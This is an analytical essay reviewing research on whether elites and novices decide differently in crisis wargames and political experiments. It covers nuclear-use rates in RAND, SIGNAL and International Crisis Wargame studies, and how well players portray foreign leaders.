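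Experience can also make people too sure of themselves. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 5,000 experts in many fields, who tended to think their estimates were more precise than they were. In another study, executives of American football teams overestimated the players they drafted and paid too much for them. A former official in a crisis game might misread a rival with great confidence and decide poorly as a result. Perhaps the person in office would make the same poor decision, if they would be just as confident.

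### Losses, gambles and failing programmes

Politicians are about as easily swayed by wording as anyone else. Sheffer and colleagues based one of their experiments on a problem about a disease that, in the standard version, threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people will die, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody will. Most people prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

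Among politicians, 41% chose the gamble when they read about gains and 80% when they read about losses. Among citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. The change in wording raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points among politicians and 35 among citizens.

Sheffer and colleagues ran two more experiments that allow the same comparison. In one, participants decided whether to extend a government loan programme that had lost money. In the other, they chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% of each, one of which was presented as the existing policy.

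| Experiment | Choice | Politicians | Citizens | Treatment | Effect on politicians | Effect on citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Take the gamble | 63% | 54% | Describe outcomes as losses | +39 points | +35 points |
| Loan programme | Extend it | 84% | 71% | Larger past loss | −5 points | −2 points |
| Economic plans | Keep the existing plan | 67% | 64% | Present a plan as existing policy | +35 points | +28 points |

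The last row shows how much support for a plan rises when it is the existing policy. Between 154 and 382 politicians took part in each experiment. The effects on politicians and citizens differ by 4, 3 and 7 points, with margins of error of roughly 15, 8 and 10 points, so none of the differences is distinguishable from zero.

The clearest gap between politicians and citizens was in support for a loan programme that had lost money. In the scenario, the government had lent $500 million and got back either $450 million or $300 million. When the department running the programme asked for another $100 million, 84% of politicians agreed, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians towards the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing to fund something because of the money already spent on it.

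But this may not be a fallacy, because officials in the scenario projected that the extra $100 million would be recovered in full, along with everything lost so far. Anyone who believed them had good reason to agree. The experiment also had no version without a past loss, so it can't show whether politicians would have been just as keen on a new programme with the same promised return. And if past losses were the reason for their support, support should have been higher when the loss was larger, but it was slightly lower.

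Politicians may instead have more faith in official projections, or more sympathy for small businesses. General attitudes to government spending don't explain the gap, since even politicians who were sceptical of government intervention supported the extension 81% of the time, ten points more than the public. Matching the citizens to the politicians by age and sex made little difference in most of the experiments, so those characteristics don't fully explain these gaps.

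Half of the respondents in the loan experiment also read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Support fell from 86% to 81% among politicians, which could be chance, and from 72% to 70% among citizens. Reading about the pressures of office seems to be a weak substitute for facing them, at least for people who know the scenario is hypothetical.

Jonathan Renshon found that, in one respect, leaders were less prone to escalation than other people. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), he recruited political and military leaders from an executive programme at Harvard and compared them with people of similar demographic background. Before the main task, he made some participants worry about losing status. The two tasks, described in a book chapter of the same title, were a hypothetical investment that had started badly and the "Island Game",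 which measured whether people kept committing resources to a failing course of action.

In Renshon's study, the fear of losing status made people more likely to escalate, but having power weakened this effect among leaders. This matters for crisis games, in which rivals often humiliate each other in public. A student playing a president might escalate after an insult that a real leader would have ignored. However, the leaders in the study were officials taking a course, and a head of government has more status to lose.

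Traders provide a case in which professionals were more biased. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005), Michael Haigh and John List gave the same series of bets to 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. Each bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. For every $1 staked, the average gain is

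(1/3 × $2.50) − (2/3 × $1) ≈ $0.17.

The bet is favourable, but people who look at one round at a time see a loss two times in three. Over three rounds with equal stakes, one win is enough to come out ahead, so the chance of an overall loss is (2/3)³, or about 30%. Someone who dislikes losses will therefore bet more when the results arrive in batches of three, even though the bets are the same.

Students bet more when they saw their results in batches, and traders showed the same pattern even more strongly. Haigh and List had expected that experience might weaken this effect. List had earlier found that experienced dealers in sports memorabilia were less reluctant than novices to part with things they had just been given, which fits the claim by Hafner-Burton and colleagues that experience reduces loss aversion. But the dealers were trading familiar goods, while floor traders, who check prices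 all day, may have learned to react to every small loss.

### Doing something or doing nothing

Experienced decision-makers and students differ most on whether to act. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave military officers a counterterrorism decision, then repeated the experiment with students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers.

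The gap in support for inaction is therefore more than 23 points, large enough to change the result of a game. If ten student teams and ten officer teams played the scenario, three or four of the student teams might choose to wait, compared with perhaps one of the officer teams. Officers were also more likely than students to settle for an option that was good enough instead of looking for the best one, which fits the idea that experienced people rely on quick rules of thumb.

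As Druckman and Kam objected, the comparison can't show why the groups differed. The officers' profession may explain more than their seniority. Military training rewards people who produce a plan, and an officer who recommends doing nothing may seem to be avoiding the question. Diplomats with equally long careers might have been more patient than the students. A game that recruits retired officers to play a civilian cabinet could therefore replace one unrepresentative pool of players with another.

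### Why so few paired experiments show a gap

These findings are compatible with Kertzer's because his count covered only effect differences. The officers' preference for action, the elites' higher demands and the politicians' support for the loan programme are all differences in level. When researchers varied the situation, the two groups usually responded similarly. The threat of a fine backfired among both executives and students, and the wording of the disease problem shifted politicians' and citizens' choices by almost the same amount.

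Renshon's leaders and the Chicago traders are exceptions, and Kertzer's count is consistent with some exceptions. A study is also more likely to become well known if professionals behave surprisingly than if they behave like students. Guillaume Fréchette's review, *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students* (2015), gives a more balanced picture than the famous cases. In most of the experiments he examined, researchers would have drawn the same conclusion about the theory they were testing, whichever group had played.

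Paired experiments may also hide some effects of experience. The economists Steven Levitt and John List argue in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?* (2006) that people's choices depend on who is watching, the context of the decision and how the participants were selected, as well as the money at stake. A paired experiment keeps the setting the same for both groups, so it leaves out the briefings, staff and public scrutiny that officials, unlike students, know how to handle.

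The results from the Chinese managers suggest that some of the difference between experienced people and students reappears when the task resembles real work. A wargame lasts for hours and includes maps, intelligence reports and opponents who respond, so experience has more chances to affect the result than in a one-page questionnaire.

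## Do wargames turn out differently when experts or officials play?

Wargame research has no set of comparisons as large as Kertzer's 162, because organisers rarely run the same game with both officials and novices. The available evidence is mixed. American officials and strategists who played Cold War games seldom used nuclear weapons, and seem to have been more cautious than students in similar games. But in the largest modern experiment, games with more expert players ended in nuclear use about as often as other games.

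### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, each built a simulation called the Cold War Game. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, John Emery (2021) reconstructed both from RAND's archives.

The mathematics division wanted a game that could test strategies as an experiment tests a theory. The players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies and could see one another's boards. A table set three levels of damage from a hydrogen bomb, the highest of which wiped out 60% of the target's capital, 40% of its population and 30% of its military. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and the third player, a composite Middle East, then occupied both. The final game ended in atomic war after about two simulated years.

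RAND's social scientists found this design ridiculous and created their own. Their players took the parts of leaders in Washington, Moscow and western Europe, and could try anything the referees thought plausible. They moved in secret, and a "Committee on Nature" surprised them with famines, deaths and riots. RAND ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. The last game took a month, and its 13 participants included three senior State Department officers.

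Emery attributes the difference to realism. He argues that the social scientists' game made players feel the weight of their decisions, while the mathematicians' game reduced mass death to a known percentage. He has one good piece of evidence that a game can change people's behavior. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that players who had called for bold policies in lectures or in print usually became cautious once they had to make the decisions themselves. But Davison was comparing their play with their public statements, so his recollection doesn't show what they would have done in the mathematicians' game.

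The two games differed in their players as well as their rules. The mathematicians' game had only one political scientist among its players, while the social scientists recruited specialists on the countries involved. RAND would have had to swap the players to separate their effect from that of the rules.

| | Mathematicians' rules | Social scientists' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly mathematicians | Repeated nuclear use | Not tried |
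| Mostly area specialists, some officials | Not tried | No nuclear use |

Half the table is empty, so the rules, the players or both could explain the result. More games also wouldn't separate the effects of the two, because each division designed the game it played. Someone who believes nuclear war is calculable may write rules that make it calculable, and may also be quicker to start one.

In the social scientists' game, the American team could follow whatever strategy it judged best, while the other teams had to do what they thought their governments would do. The Americans' restraint therefore partly reflected what they thought the president should do, and only partly what they thought he would do.

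### When officials faced the nuclear decision

Davison took the social scientists' format to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and American officials were soon playing similar games. Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined the records of 26 games from 1958 to 1972, whose players included diplomats, military officers and civilian nuclear strategists. Some players were very senior, including McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told the institution that two of the 1964 games in the Sigma series had very influential players.

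Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games. Even if all 26 had used the same scenario, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. But the scenarios varied widely, and the rate depends on how dangerous they were. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, complains that Pauly's appendix describes most of them in only a few words. One entry is little more than "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect any group of players to launch a nuclear strike. At least one game was a hard test, though, because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could. The players still saw no point in using them.

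Pauly also recorded the reasons players gave for holding back. They mentioned the risk of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of military need in nine, damage to their reputation in eight, ethical objections in three and worry about setting a precedent in one. Ludvik thought that about a quarter of these classifications were debatable, but the broad pattern doesn't depend on a few cases.

According to Ludvik, Pauly found the officials and strategists much more cautious than undergraduates who had played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. This is the best evidence that a wargame's outcome depends on who plays. However, the two groups did not play the same games, and RAND's experience suggests that a change of rules can have a large effect. The students were also much younger than the strategists and lacked their access to classified briefings, so it isn't clear which difference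 mattered.

### Why a survey of the public is a poor comparison

Pauly's result is often contrasted with a survey experiment, *Atomic Aversion* (2013), in which Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked members of the American public about a strike on a terrorist target. They found that many would accept a nuclear weapon if it was more likely to succeed than a conventional one. Pauly studied policymakers instead because the public does not make these decisions, as the Belfer Center notes in *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, a notice for one of his talks.

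These results don't establish that the public is willing to use nuclear weapons and officials are not, because almost everything else differed too. Pauly's players argued in teams, often for days, and had to deal with the results of their moves, while the survey's respondents answered alone within minutes. Many of the officials' opponents could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which was the most common reason for restraint, whereas the terrorist group in the survey could not. The survey also took place some forty years after the last of the games.

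Switching from a survey to a game can by itself change the answer. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used both to study whether countries become more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, with a small blast or an electromagnetic pulse, as well as the usual high-yield bombs.

In one survey, 208 people advised an imaginary leader during a crisis. The researchers' model implies that 33% recommended some kind of nuclear use when only high-yield weapons were available, and 64% when tailored ones were also available. In the same researchers' wargame, the figure was 73% in both conditions.

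The survey's estimates of support for nuclear use also depended heavily on what counted as a recommendation. Respondents could choose as many options as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only those who ranked a nuclear option first, support fell to about 9% without tailored weapons and 15% with them. Someone who had only the survey could therefore report public support as either 64% or 15%.

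Players' personal traits also had different effects in the survey and the game. In the survey, the odds that people aged 30 or over would recommend nuclear use were about a third of those for younger people. In the game, age made almost no difference, so an analyst who used the survey results to correct for the players' youth would have made a large, unnecessary adjustment.

### SIGNAL and its 425 games

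The wargame in that comparison is SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands). Three players each run an invented country for five rounds, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players score points for building infrastructure, controlling resources and keeping territory. Reddie and Goldblum analysed 1,275 player records from 425 games, which they described as the largest wargaming dataset they knew of.

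Reddie and Goldblum drew players from a convenience sample, from a social science laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that the game's designers had also sought out military and national security staff. Everyone answered questions about their background before playing, so Reddie and Goldblum could check whether games with more experts turned out differently.

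They used logistic regression, which models the odds of an event instead of its probability. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a 73% chance of nuclear use means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each x is a trait, such as the number of players in the game who have worked in national security. One more such player adds b to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds themselves by eᵇ. A coefficient of 0 multiplies them by 1 and so changes nothing.

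| Outcome | Trait | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use in the game | Each player with a national security background | +0.081 | 1.08 | None |
| | Each player reporting nuclear knowledge | −0.075 | 0.93 | None |
| | Each player with a degree | −0.004 | 1.00 | None |
| High-yield nuclear use in the game | Each player with a national security background | +0.337 | 1.40 | p < 0.05 |
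| | Each right-leaning player | −0.330 | 0.72 | p < 0.01 |
| This player uses nuclear weapons first | Woman | −0.334 | 0.72 | p < 0.05 |
| | Reports nuclear knowledge | −0.303 | 0.74 | p < 0.10 |
| | National security background | +0.062 | 1.06 | None |

None of the three markers of expertise made a significant difference to whether players used nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum call the differences negligible, but their estimates are too imprecise to show that. For one extra player with a national security background, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% lower odds of nuclear use to nearly 50% higher odds. If nuclear weapons were used in 73% of games without such players, the figure for games with three of them could be anywhere from 58% to 89%.

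The exceptions concern who fired first and which weapon they used. The estimate for women is a 28% reduction in the odds of being the first to use a nuclear weapon, which would lower an average nuclear-armed player's chance from 36% to 29%. The estimate for people who said they knew about nuclear issues is almost as large, but less certain. By contrast, each extra player who had worked in national security raised the odds of high-yield use by 40%, which would increase the chance of it in an average game from 71% to 78%.

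Each model tested seven coefficients, so a few significant results could appear by chance. If the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that Kertzer used is applied to each model separately, the only result that remains significant is that games with more right-leaning players saw less high-yield use, which few people would have predicted. The two results about first use and the one about national security careers are therefore weak evidence that knowing what nuclear weapons do makes people reluctant to start a nuclear war, or that a career in defence makes them readier to use the largest bombs.

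Reddie and Goldblum also modelled nuclear use player by player, but this model adds little evidence about individuals. Its main coefficients are the same as in the model of whole games, and its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is exactly double. That suggests the analysis counted both nuclear-armed players in a game as having used nuclear weapons if either of them had.

Few of SIGNAL's players were elites. Reddie and Goldblum note that the term usually means current or former senior policymakers, and that very few of their players were over 50. A player with two years as a junior analyst could count as having a national security background. The results may show that a little expertise doesn't change much in this game, but they can't show how senior policymakers would play it.

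SIGNAL also gives players little chance to use their experience. Its designers made the countries abstract so that players wouldn't copy real ones. To avoid biasing the result, they also made nuclear attacks require similar resources to other military actions and left it to players to punish anyone who used them. Letchford and colleagues report that some players ignored the goals, provoked others for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random. The fixed ending also mattered, because nobody can retaliate after the fifth round. When Reddie and Goldblum left out each game's final round, nuclear use in games without tailored weapons fell from 73% to 61%.

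A diplomat's sense of how allies would react to a nuclear strike earns no points in a game like SIGNAL. The Chinese managers outplayed students by the widest margin when the task resembled their own work. If the same holds for officials, SIGNAL is among the games where they are least likely to stand out.

### The International Crisis Wargame

A more realistic game attracted more experienced players. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 people play in 115 teams at places such as the US Naval War College, Harvard, Sandia National Laboratories, and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power whose neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. Some teams, chosen at random, had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour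 from launching nuclear weapons, and some learned that the neighbour had such a cyber weapon.

Fifty-six percent of the players described themselves as senior professionals, with at least 15 years' experience, and 18% were students or in entry-level jobs. The group was far more senior than a typical class or online panel, but it still differed from a cabinet, since only 27% had worked in government and 16% had nuclear expertise.

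No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. Every team that used them had the cyber weapon, which seems to have made them overconfident.

Schneider and colleagues left the effect of expertise to future research, but the simplest comparison shows little effect. In the second scenario, teams with at least one nuclear expert used nuclear weapons in 6 of 48 plays, and teams without one did so in 3 of 49. The teams with experts used them twice as often, but with only nine cases, this could easily be chance. About four-fifths of the teams in each group put their nuclear forces on alert. Age made no visible difference either. One of the 13 teams with an average age under 30 used nuclear weapons, as did one of the 15 teams with an average age of 50 or more.

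A fuller analysis has been slow to appear. The Hoover Institution's page on the game, which puts the final number of players at over 600, mentions expertise as a subject of published and forthcoming work, but none of the papers it lists is about expertise. Schneider described the result informally in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, saying that cyber experts and nuclear experts "play the crises very similarly" and differ mainly in detail. For instance, a cyber expert might think of calling up reservists to protect networks at home, which would not occur to most other players. Because she was comparing two kinds of expert, her account does not show how either would differ from a novice. A later Stanford game also recruited national security experts, but compared them with language models.

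Playing in teams may hide some differences between individuals. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" by the rest of the team. If most students and most officials are cautious, a vote will usually restrain the few who aren't, so teams from both groups will make similar decisions even if their most aggressive members differ. But if the others defer to one confident expert, that person's view could decide what the team does. SIGNAL's players decided alone, so nobody could overrule them.

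Nuclear use varied much more from one game to another than it did between the groups within any of them.

| Game | Players | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND mathematicians' game | Mostly mathematicians | In several games |
| RAND social scientists' game | Area specialists, some officials | 0 of 4 games |
| Games studied by Pauly | Officials, officers and strategists | 2 of 26 games |
| SIGNAL | Students, online workers, some professionals | About 73% of 425 games |
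| International Crisis Wargame, second scenario | Mostly experienced professionals | 9 of 97 teams |

The games with senior players have the lowest rates in the table. Elites may be more cautious, but people in those games also played in teams with a detailed scenario, which could explain the low rates instead. The young teams in the International Crisis Wargame help to separate the two explanations. Their rate of one in 13 was close to that of the older teams and far below SIGNAL's 73%. This favours Emery's emphasis on design, although 13 teams is a small sample, and young people at a naval college or Stanford may be more cautious than people who play for pay online.

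### Should wargames insist on elite players?

Researchers have argued about this since 2018, when Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues promoted games like SIGNAL in *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science*. Five RAND researchers replied in the same journal with *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), which questioned whether players who aren't elites can answer questions about national and international security.

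PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, advises that a game meant to answer questions needs players whose expertise and demographics match those of real decision-makers. Ludvik draws a similar lesson from Pauly's work and warns against assuming that surveys of the public represent decision-makers' views. The case for matching players to decision-makers is strongest for games meant to predict a level, such as how often a president would order a strike, and is also strong where the outcome depends on knowledge that novices lack.

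Reddie and Goldblum reply by citing Kertzer's finding that elites and the public seldom respond differently, and add that markers of "elite-ness" made little difference in their own game, SIGNAL. Neither point settles the matter. Kertzer counted how often effects differed between the two groups in surveys, which doesn't show how often officials would use nuclear weapons in a game. SIGNAL had too few senior players to test whether senior players behave differently. Letchford and colleagues, who designed SIGNAL, make the more modest claim that it complements traditional games but doesn't offer the contact with professional policymakers that those games often provide.

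A better defence of games with novices is that they can be repeated. A hundred officials, the number Hafner-Burton found in two years, are enough for 33 three-player games. If half of those games end in nuclear use, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 points for 425 games played by novices. The novices' result would then have a smaller typical error as an estimate of the officials' rate, as long as the two groups' true rates were within about 8 points of each other. If the gap was larger, it would be better to use the officials.

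The case for using novices is stronger when the aim is to measure how changing a scenario affects the outcome. If the organiser divided the 33 games between a treatment and a control condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 49 percentage points or more. Hardly any realistic change to a scenario would have so large an effect. A study of officials alone could therefore easily miss something important, such as the danger of the cyber weapon in the International Crisis Wargame. In that game, nuclear use was 0% among teams without the cyber weapon and 21% among teams that had it and weren't vulnerable themselves.

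So the choice depends on how large the gap is, and nobody has measured it well. Results from the Stanford undergraduates suggest that it could be large, but those from the young teams in the International Crisis Wargame suggest that it could be small. In lecture slides on wargaming, Reddie (2024) still listed elite and non-elite play among the open questions. Answering that question for nuclear use would take a very large study. If novices used nuclear weapons in 9% of games and officials in 18%, researchers would need about 220 teams of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five players per team, they would have to recruit about 1,100 officials.

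## How well can players portray someone unlike themselves?

Recruiting more officials would help with only some of the roles in a crisis game. Retired American officials could play the American cabinet, but few organisers can persuade serving Chinese or Russian officials to play the rival government. Those roles usually go to people from another country who have lived under a different political system.

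### Resembling someone and knowing them

A player can portray someone faithfully either by resembling them or by knowing how they decide. A former defence secretary who plays a defence secretary can do what seems right to her. If she is enough like the person in office, their decisions will match, even if neither could explain why. A historian who plays a Soviet premier after twenty years in Soviet archives has to rely on his knowledge of how the premier decided. He may hate an order but give it because the evidence suggests the premier would have.

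Players who rely on their resemblance to a leader go wrong when they differ from the leader in something that affects the decision, such as tolerance of risk. They don't notice the mistake, because the wrong decision feels natural to them. Players who rely on their knowledge of the leader go wrong when the evidence is thin or out of date. Even players who know the leader's record well can fall back on their own judgement when they have only ten minutes to decide.

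The instructions affect whether players follow their own preferences or forecast what the people they portray would do. In the RAND social scientists' game, only the American team was free to follow its own judgement, so comparing Washington's caution with Moscow's would have meant comparing the American team's preferences with the Soviet team's forecast of Soviet behaviour.

### What a role does to a player

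Playing a role can lead people to make choices far from their own preferences. They read a brief on what the portrayed person wants and fears, pursue an assigned objective, and hear arguments from their teammates. A student who thinks force is almost never justified might order a strike if her brief says that losing an island would end her presidency and two advisers insist that time is running out.

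*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop strategy game about AI in which teams play governments and technology companies. Many players arrived worried about the dangers of AI. But no team delayed the release of the most advanced kind of system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The game gives each team victory conditions, so the players' goals may have outweighed their beliefs. Earlier versions had no formal victory conditions, but the paper does not compare them with later ones, so the effect of the goals is unknown.

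A brief that pulls players away from their own preferences brings them closer to its writer's view of the person they portray, which may be wrong. If a brief describes a foreign leader as willing to risk war for regional dominance, and the players then risk a war, the organiser has learned little about the leader.

Players' own personalities still affect their choices when they take on a role. *Peace Agreement, Intractable Conflict, Escalation Trajectory*, by Beer, Sinclair and colleagues, describes a laboratory simulation of conflict in which people with dominant personalities made more conflictual choices than people with submissive ones, repeating an earlier finding. The situation also affected choices, as participants at first responded to hostile acts with milder ones and matched them only after several had occurred. If dominant people also volunteer to play the president, a game could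 be more warlike than its scenario warrants.

Other players may also confuse the role with the person. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes an experiment in which speakers argued for or against Fidel Castro. The audience knew the positions had been assigned at random, but still overwhelmingly rated the pro-Castro speakers as more left-wing. A player who expects to be judged this way, perhaps by colleagues or a future employer, might soften an unpopular role.

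Teams correct some of these distortions. If five players make independent errors of similar size, the error in their average judgement is typically less than half as large as one player's (1/√5 ≈ 0.45). But averaging doesn't reduce errors they share, and five Americans who play China's leadership together may share errors because they all learned about China from the same newspapers.

### Casting the leaders of 1914

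One early project tried to make players resemble the people they portrayed. In *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*, Hermann and Hermann (1967) cast students as the leaders of five European powers in the crisis of July 1914 and matched them to those leaders' personalities. They ran the game twice at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961.

Hermann and Hermann first had to decide whom the players would portray. They looked for the people with the most influence, who were not always the most senior. For France they chose Philippe Berthelot, a foreign affairs official. The president and premier were away in Russia that July, and the acting foreign minister was the minister of justice, a novice in foreign affairs who relied heavily on Berthelot. For Austria-Hungary they passed over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old and recovering from a serious illness, and chose Conrad,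 partly because he had left more written material than the other key figures.

They then searched biographical and autobiographical writing for signs of each leader's personality. They took their list of traits from standard psychological questionnaires, such as Raymond Cattell's Sixteen Personality Factor test. Students could fill in such questionnaires, so the traits offered a way to compare them with dead statesmen. The researchers also wrote personality sketches of the leaders and disguised the diplomatic messages of 1914 so that players wouldn't recognise the crisis.

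The matching of students to leaders was rough, because Hermann and Hermann could examine only a small sample of each leader's writing and did not check whether a second reader would have found the same traits. They called the traits tentative approximations. The matching also covered only personality, so even a student with Berthelot's temperament lacked his years in the French foreign ministry.

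The disguise was imperfect too. When asked afterwards which historical events the game resembled, most players ticked several, and six of the nine messengers who carried notes between teams included the First World War. One messenger seems to have suggested the parallel to several players near the end of a run. A player who recognises 1914 knows how badly it ended, unlike the real leaders at the time.

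Two runs were too few for the game's outcome to prove much. Even if both had ended in a general war, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of war would run from about 16% to 100%. Hermann and Hermann said that the data could only illustrate what a larger programme might do, and they presented the work as a trial of a method for evaluating simulations. They had been unsure whether to publish it. Six years later, nobody had done a fuller set of historical runs.

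A larger programme would also have needed some runs in which the students' personalities did not fit their roles. Without them, it would be unclear whether a game departed from history because it had the wrong players or the wrong rules. In *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, an appraisal of the simulation used in the 1914 runs, Thorson (1974) quotes Charles Hermann's more general warning that the question of validity changes significantly once human beings take part.

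### Mirror-imaging and stereotypes

Players who are not much like the person they portray, and who lack good evidence about that person, have to guess how he or she thinks. One common error is mirror-imaging, in which players assume that a rival reasons as they do. An American playing a Chinese leader might accept a compromise because it would look generous in Washington, without asking how it would look in Beijing.

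Players can also exaggerate how much a rival differs from them. According to Harvard Magazine, policymakers often attribute another government's aggression to deep hostility but excuse their own provocations as the result of being cornered. A player with this habit might portray a rival as more belligerent than it is.

Kertzer and colleagues use a model from the psychologist Daniel Ames that predicts which error is more likely. Leaving out random error, it is

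Y = D × E + (1 − D) × S.

Y is a person's estimate of what someone else prefers, E is the person's own preference, and S is their stereotype of the other person's group. D is how similar the other person seems, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (exactly alike). People mostly project their own views onto someone they see as similar and mostly use a stereotype for someone they see as different.

Suppose an American player has to judge how favourably a Chinese leader would view a compromise, on a scale from 0 to 100. The player would personally rate the compromise 70, a rating based on the player's stereotype of Chinese leaders would be 20, and the leader's true rating is 45.

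| How similar the leader seems (D) | Player's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 15 too high |
| 0.5 | 45 | None |
| 0.2 | 30 | 15 too low |

The player in the middle row is right by luck, because two errors cancel out. If the leader's true rating were 85, no value of D would produce it, since the estimate always falls between 20 and 70. The player would need a better starting point. Choosing a player who resembles the leader improves E, and teaching the player about the leader improves S. Telling players to "think like the Chinese" may only lower D, making them rely more on a stereotype without making it more accurate.

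The model is only a rough guide to role-play, because it describes how people guess others' views, and a game adds goals and teammates. It still shows why one portrayal can contain both kinds of error.

### Western players in Chinese roles

Intelligence Rising has regularly put Western players in Chinese roles. Its teams usually represent the governments of the United States and China and a technology company from each country. Three facilitators, who also helped design the game, pooled their impressions of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many players, who came mainly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable portraying Western governments and companies than Chinese ones.

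The facilitators were not sure that more confident portrayals were more accurate. Players also grew more confident over the years as they arrived knowing more about AI risk, but people can know about AI without knowing how decisions are made in Beijing. Players may feel comfortable in a role only because they already have opinions about it, so an American could be comfortable playing an American president and still portray one inaccurately.

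American players struggled with some American roles. Every two turns, which represent four years, the game has a presidential election decided by a dice roll weighted by events. A team that has been playing a Democrat may suddenly have to play a Republican, and the facilitators found that even US citizens were not adept at switching quickly. The players may have disliked the other party, known too little about it, or been reluctant to abandon a strategy they had just built.

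Portrayals of new Republican presidents varied a lot between games. The facilitators think this reflects real uncertainty about what such a president's policy would be. But the variation alone isn't enough to show that, because the portrayals would also vary if the players had little idea how a Republican president would decide and each team guessed differently.

The portrayals of China had more in common. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, though nobody had told them to and the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. Players also tended to have the Chinese government prioritize AI safety, and they portrayed it as at least as careful as the American government.

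Both features may be accurate, but the Ames model would also predict them if players combined their own concern about AI with a stereotype of China in which state and company are one. The rules may have reinforced the stereotype, because facilitators made it harder for the American government than for the Chinese government to nationalise a company.

If players from China also merged the two teams and put safety first, the Western portrayals would look more credible. No published game seems to have included that comparison for Chinese leaders, or for Soviet or Russian ones. RAND recruited specialists on the countries in its game, which should have given its Moscow team more knowledge than most, but it had no Soviet players to compare them with. Even Chinese players would be an imperfect comparison, since a student from Shanghai shares a language and schooling with China's leaders but has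 never held their posts.

### Experts misjudge people too

Expertise may not solve the problem, because experts can misjudge even people in their own country. American foreign policy elites think the public is more isolationist than it is. Across 24 questions in surveys by Kertzer and colleagues, the correlation between the public's actual support for a policy and the elites' average estimate was only 0.06, so the estimates were almost useless for telling popular policies from unpopular ones. In similar studies of domestic politics, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.82.

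Elites seem to have shared a stereotype of ordinary Americans as isolationist. Both those who supported engagement abroad and those who opposed it underestimated public support for it. If they had mainly projected their own views, the supporters would have overestimated public support, so projection can't explain most of the error.

An experiment in 2018 tested more directly how well elites can judge the public's views. In it, 588 elites and 1,000 members of the public were asked about sending American troops to repel an invader. Half of each group read that NATO supported the operation, and half that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised the public's approval by 19 percentage points, but it raised elites' estimates of that approval by only 4.

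| Average underestimate of public support | NATO opposed | NATO in favour |
|---|---|---|
| By elites | 28 points | 43 points |
| By the public | 13 points | 28 points |

The public estimated its own opinions more accurately than the elites did, by about 15 points in each condition. But it was no better at estimating the effect of NATO's support. Both groups' errors grew by 15 points when NATO was in favour, so both underestimated that effect by the same amount.

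Working in politics did not reliably make the elites more accurate. People in Congress underestimated NATO's effect much as academics and journalists did, and the most educated respondents made the largest errors. The elites' general view of the public predicted their accuracy better. Those who saw Americans as strongly isolationist were 8 to 12 points further off than those who did not.

These errors could affect any game in which experts decide how voters react. In many wargames the organisers play everyone who has no team, including the public. Organisers from the foreign policy world might have voters punish a president at the polls for joining a NATO operation that real voters would have backed.

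Portraying one leader is different from estimating the opinions of 300 million people. A diplomat who has met a foreign minister a dozen times may predict that minister far better than they can predict the average voter. Still, the surveys show that people can spend years in foreign policy and hold a confident, widely shared and mistaken view of other people, even when polls that would correct it are easy to find.

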